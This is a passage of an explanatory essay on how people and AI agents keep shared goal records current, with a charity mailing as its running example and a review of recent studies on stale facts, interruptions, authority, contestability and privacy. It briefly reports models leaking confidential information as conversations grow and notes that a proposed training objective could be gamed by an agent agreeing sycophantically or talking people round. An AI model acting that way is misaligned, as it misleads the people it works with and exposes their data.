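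Their own prototype revises its notes when new information arrives, instead of waiting for a question. It looks for old entries that the information might affect, including entries on related subjects. A model then decides whether each entry is still active or stale, and marks a fact as unknown if the old version is unsafe to rely on and nothing has replaced it. With this system, GPT-4o mini's overall score rose from 9% to 68%. The system got at least 75% right when a question assumed the old fact, but only 32% to 43% on practical requests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did better without it. Marking entries seems to stop a model repeating old facts more reliably than it helps the model act on new ones.

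*PACMI* (2026) proposes storing links that show which entries depend on which, so that software can trace a change to the entries it affects. Old entries can stay as history. If the charity linked the officer's review to the mailing date, moving the date would flag the review as doubtful. The old date would still help explain why the officer had booked the wrong week. People or software have to create the links, and they may get some wrong or miss others, such as the link between the mailing date and the officer's holiday.

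A change must also reach agents that have already started work. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models during 165 tasks on test websites, such as a shop and a map. About 60% of the way through, a message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six, completed 91 of the 165 tasks when it was told of an added requirement and 22 when it wasn't. It completed most of the 91 within ten actions of the interruption. It may have failed some of the other 74 because the tasks were hard rather than because of the interruption.

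However, the study didn't test the harder case, where a new message makes finished work wrong. If the agent has already emailed 4,000 people under the five-year rule when the manager corrects it, following the new rule from then on won't help those people. Shi and DiFranzo found that only two of the 63 documents they reviewed clearly described a way to recover from or reverse an agent's actions. They also point out that restoring a saved copy can bring back files but can't undo a notification that has already gone out. The charity should therefore pause the agent before changing the goal, and find out what it has already done under the old one.

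### Keeping the reasons without recording everything

All three teams that Lindley and colleagues studied failed to keep the reasons for their decisions. A change history can show that someone added a checkpoint in January, but not whether the checkpoint still serves a purpose.

The charity might write, "Import 100 records first, because the new database sends welcome emails." If someone later switches those emails off, the next reader can see that this reason for the trial no longer applies and ask whether there are others. If the plan didn't give the reason, staff might keep a pointless check for years or delete one that still protects donors.

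Lindley and colleagues suggest keeping the reasoning that people would need later to judge a decision. Recording every conversation doesn't solve the problem, as the researchers' own pile of meeting transcripts shows. In practice, the team would probably write one sentence on why it chose an option and another on what it rejected, for the few decisions that someone is likely to question.

Molinaro and colleagues warn that asking people to endorse every change to their goals could also burden them. They suggest relying on some existing entries, updating others from new evidence and asking people about the rest. Provisional goals for exploratory work would need fewer updates.

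Lindley and colleagues suggest that a question is worth the interruption when the next action is hard to reverse, responsibility is passing to someone else, or the team is about to commit to one interpretation. By these tests, the charity's agent should ask whether the audience is still right before it sends the mailing, but can fix a misspelt street without asking. Neither group measured how long such upkeep takes or how many mistakes it prevents. Most teams will reasonably stop doing it if it takes an hour a week and prevents one wrong date a year.

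### Who may change a goal or waive a constraint?

Each important entry should say who may change it, because someone who can edit a file may not have the authority to make the decisions recorded in it. The database officer may be able to type a new audience into the charity's page, but the trustees choose the audience. Authority also differs between entries. The trustees can change the mailing's purpose, but they shouldn't be able to waive a donor's refusal, because that decision belongs to the donor.

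Agents can't yet be trusted to work out whose request takes priority when people disagree. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models requests from simulated users of different rank. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asked to continue it. The models were supposed to follow the higher-ranking user when requests conflicted, but even leading models often failed to do so consistently. One likely cause is that the interfaces had no separate role for each person, so everyone's requests had to go under a single "user" role, with names attached as ordinary text.

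The order of instructions can matter more than it should. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave conflicting instructions to 14 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. When both instructions came in the same message, the models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When they came in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. If the charity adds "last year's donors only" at the bottom of its page and leaves the five-year rule at the top, an agent may well follow the old rule. Staff should replace the old rule with the new one and move the old one to the history.

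Obeying the most senior person isn't always right either, because the manager outranks the database officer but knows less about the notes field. One solution is to let more people stop the work than can change it. The officer or the agent could pause the mailing over a suspicious name, but only the manager could restart it. A mistaken pause would delay the mailing by only a few hours.

### How people can object

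Research on contestable AI mostly concerns decisions about the public, such as loans and benefits, but its mechanisms also suit shared goals. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, set out a framework for such systems. A poster by Alfrink (2022) lists its five features, and the charity could have all of them:

- **Built-in safeguards:** the mail server refuses any message to a marked donor.
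- **Interactive controls:** staff can stop the agent or correct its list.
- **Explanations:** a donor can find out why the charity wrote.
- **Intervention requests:** the donor can ask a person to look at the case.
- **Tools for scrutiny:** an outside body can inspect how the charity makes its lists.

*AgentArcEval* (2025) says that when someone objects to an agent's decision, the agent should explain how it reached the result, and the objector should be able to submit evidence, correct the result or ask for human review. It also suggests measuring how long each case takes and what share of cases lead to a meaningful correction. That share is ambiguous in the same way as an approval rate, since few corrections could mean that the decisions were good or that reviewers ignored the objections.

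People can also object to a decision, the reasoning behind it, or the rule it follows. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* gives the example of a program that refuses loans to people who have taken career breaks. An applicant could object to the refusal, to the reasoning in their case (because the break was parental leave), or to the rule itself. A donor who gets an unwanted email could object to being on the list, to the charity's reading of an old note, or to any rule that ignores notes. The paper also requires objectors to give grounds. If the grounds are good, the lender might add an exception for parental leave.

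The paper argues that *computational argumentation* could support this process. This is a way of representing a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. Suppose the charity's record contains three:

1. Email this donor, because the box isn't ticked.
2. Don't email this donor, because there is a "no mail please" in the notes field. (Attacks 1.)
3. The note no longer applies, because the donor signed up again last year. (Attacks 2.)

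In a simple version, software accepts every argument that no other argument attacks, rejects the arguments those attack, and repeats with those that remain. Here it accepts 3 and rejects 2. Nothing else attacks 1, so the software accepts it and the donor gets the email. Then the donor explains that her husband signed up, using their shared address. This fourth argument attacks the third. The software now accepts 4, rejects 3, accepts 2 and rejects 1, so the donor stays off the list.

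The software can't determine whether the husband signed up, but it shows everyone that the decision depends on whether he did. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes agents that rebuild such a set of arguments after each criticism. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that people should be able to correct the links between arguments as well as the facts. These are proposals, and *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* acknowledges that complete systems would take considerable engineering.

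Some disagreements are about values, and more facts wouldn't settle them. The manager may want the largest possible appeal, while the officer would rather lose money than annoy people who gave once four years ago. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* recommends keeping such differences visible instead of forcing a consensus. The agent still has to act, and the safest choice is usually to do the part everyone accepts. It could write to last year's donors now and hold the other emails until someone with authority decides.

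The agent should be able to object too, though researchers have seldom considered AI systems that contest people's decisions. *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain and Khurana, 2026) describes an imagined agent that helps a physics teacher. When told to give a struggling student a worksheet, the agent replies that it would raise her scores but that her confusion might return in a later topic, and asks whether to flag this. The teacher still decides. The charity's agent can also propose goals, provided they stay marked as suggestions until a person with authority accepts them.

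### When the record exposes the people who keep it

The change histories and recorded objections that help keep a record trustworthy also show who missed a deadline and who argued with the manager. Molinaro and colleagues fear that such a record could lead to excessive monitoring and become a way of dictating what workers should pursue.

They want to limit who can see each goal, including managers and AI systems. Inferred goals need particular care. If the officer spends an afternoon reading about other charities' databases, an agent might infer the goal "find a new job", but it should not record that guess in a shared file.

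Even accurate records can mislead an employer. Molinaro and colleagues point out that discovering a more important goal can be a good outcome even if people then complete fewer of their goals. An officer who abandons a flawed import plan halfway through would look unproductive to a manager who counts finished goals. Such counting also encourages safe, uninformative goals, which would give the agent a poor account of what people are really trying to do.

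Telling an agent to keep secrets isn't enough protection. Yang and colleagues also had models guard confidential information from users without permission to see it, and breaches became more common as conversations went on. The charity should keep private goals somewhere that the agent can't read when it works for the manager. Promising staff that nobody will use the goal file in performance reviews would also help, though a promise protects them less than a file that managers can't open.

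### Two research programmes

Two proposals from December 2025 offer ways to help people and agents revise their goals together, one by changing the record and the other by changing the agent.

In *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, Wang and Lu propose that software keep an explicit "process layer" between the screen that people use and the models and tools that do the work. Its five parts cover the problem and its goals, the workflow, the available operations, the working materials, and reflection on whether the work needs to change. People and agents could change the layer in three ways. They could *reframe* the work, for example by deciding that the mailing should thank donors instead of asking for money. They could *reorganise* it, by moving the officer's review earlier. Or they could *reorient* it, by shifting attention from the import to the notes field. A change in one part could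 lead to changes in the others.

Wang and Lu report no experiment. Their claim that users can't reshape an agent's plan is too broad now that people can edit plans in systems such as Cocoa. They acknowledge that the structure takes effort to maintain, could fix the shape of exploratory work too early, and might contain inconsistencies that somebody has to find.

Jain and Khurana think the agent's training is the problem, because it rewards good answers rather than the work of reaching a shared understanding. They want to train agents in simulated worlds where each partner sees only part of the situation. In their example, the agent sees a student's quiz results while the teacher sees her in class, and they succeed only by working out together what confuses her. They sketch what such training might maximise:

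**J ≈ E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ_W E[d_W] − λ_G E[d_G]**

The first term is the expected reward for doing the task well, with later rewards counting for less. *d_W* measures how much the agent's beliefs about how things work differ from the person's, and *d_G* measures how much their goals differ. The two λs set how much weight each difference gets.

An agent that followed the formula literally could reduce both differences by agreeing with whatever the person believes, or by talking the person into its own view. Jain and Khurana recognise both dangers, and say the agent should challenge a person when the evidence is strongly against them. But they can't yet say how to reward useful disagreement, and people's beliefs and goals are hard to measure.

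The programmes overlap, since Jain and Khurana also want explicit models that both partners can inspect and edit. They need different tests, however.

To test the process layer, researchers could give the same agent to three groups of teams for several months. One group would have the full layer, another would have a version that doesn't pass changes on, and the third would have the same information in an ordinary file. Partway through, an important goal would change. The researchers would count how much later work still followed the old goal and how many hours each team spent on upkeep, and outsiders would judge the finished work. If the teams with the ordinary file did as well, the extra structure would be hard to justify.

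Testing the other programme would mean training two copies of a model, with only one rewarded for revising beliefs and goals with a partner. Jain and Khurana suggest measuring, among other things, whether the agent gives in to an expert who is wrong, how long people spend checking its work, and what happens when researchers deliberately disturb the shared model. The experts should be wrong in some cases and the agent in others, because a good partner has to know when to change its own mind. A third group should use the ordinary model, prompted to question its partner. Jain and Khurana accept that a well-prompted model can imitate the behaviour they want, so the special training would have to work better than prompting, and keep doing so over weeks of work with the same person.
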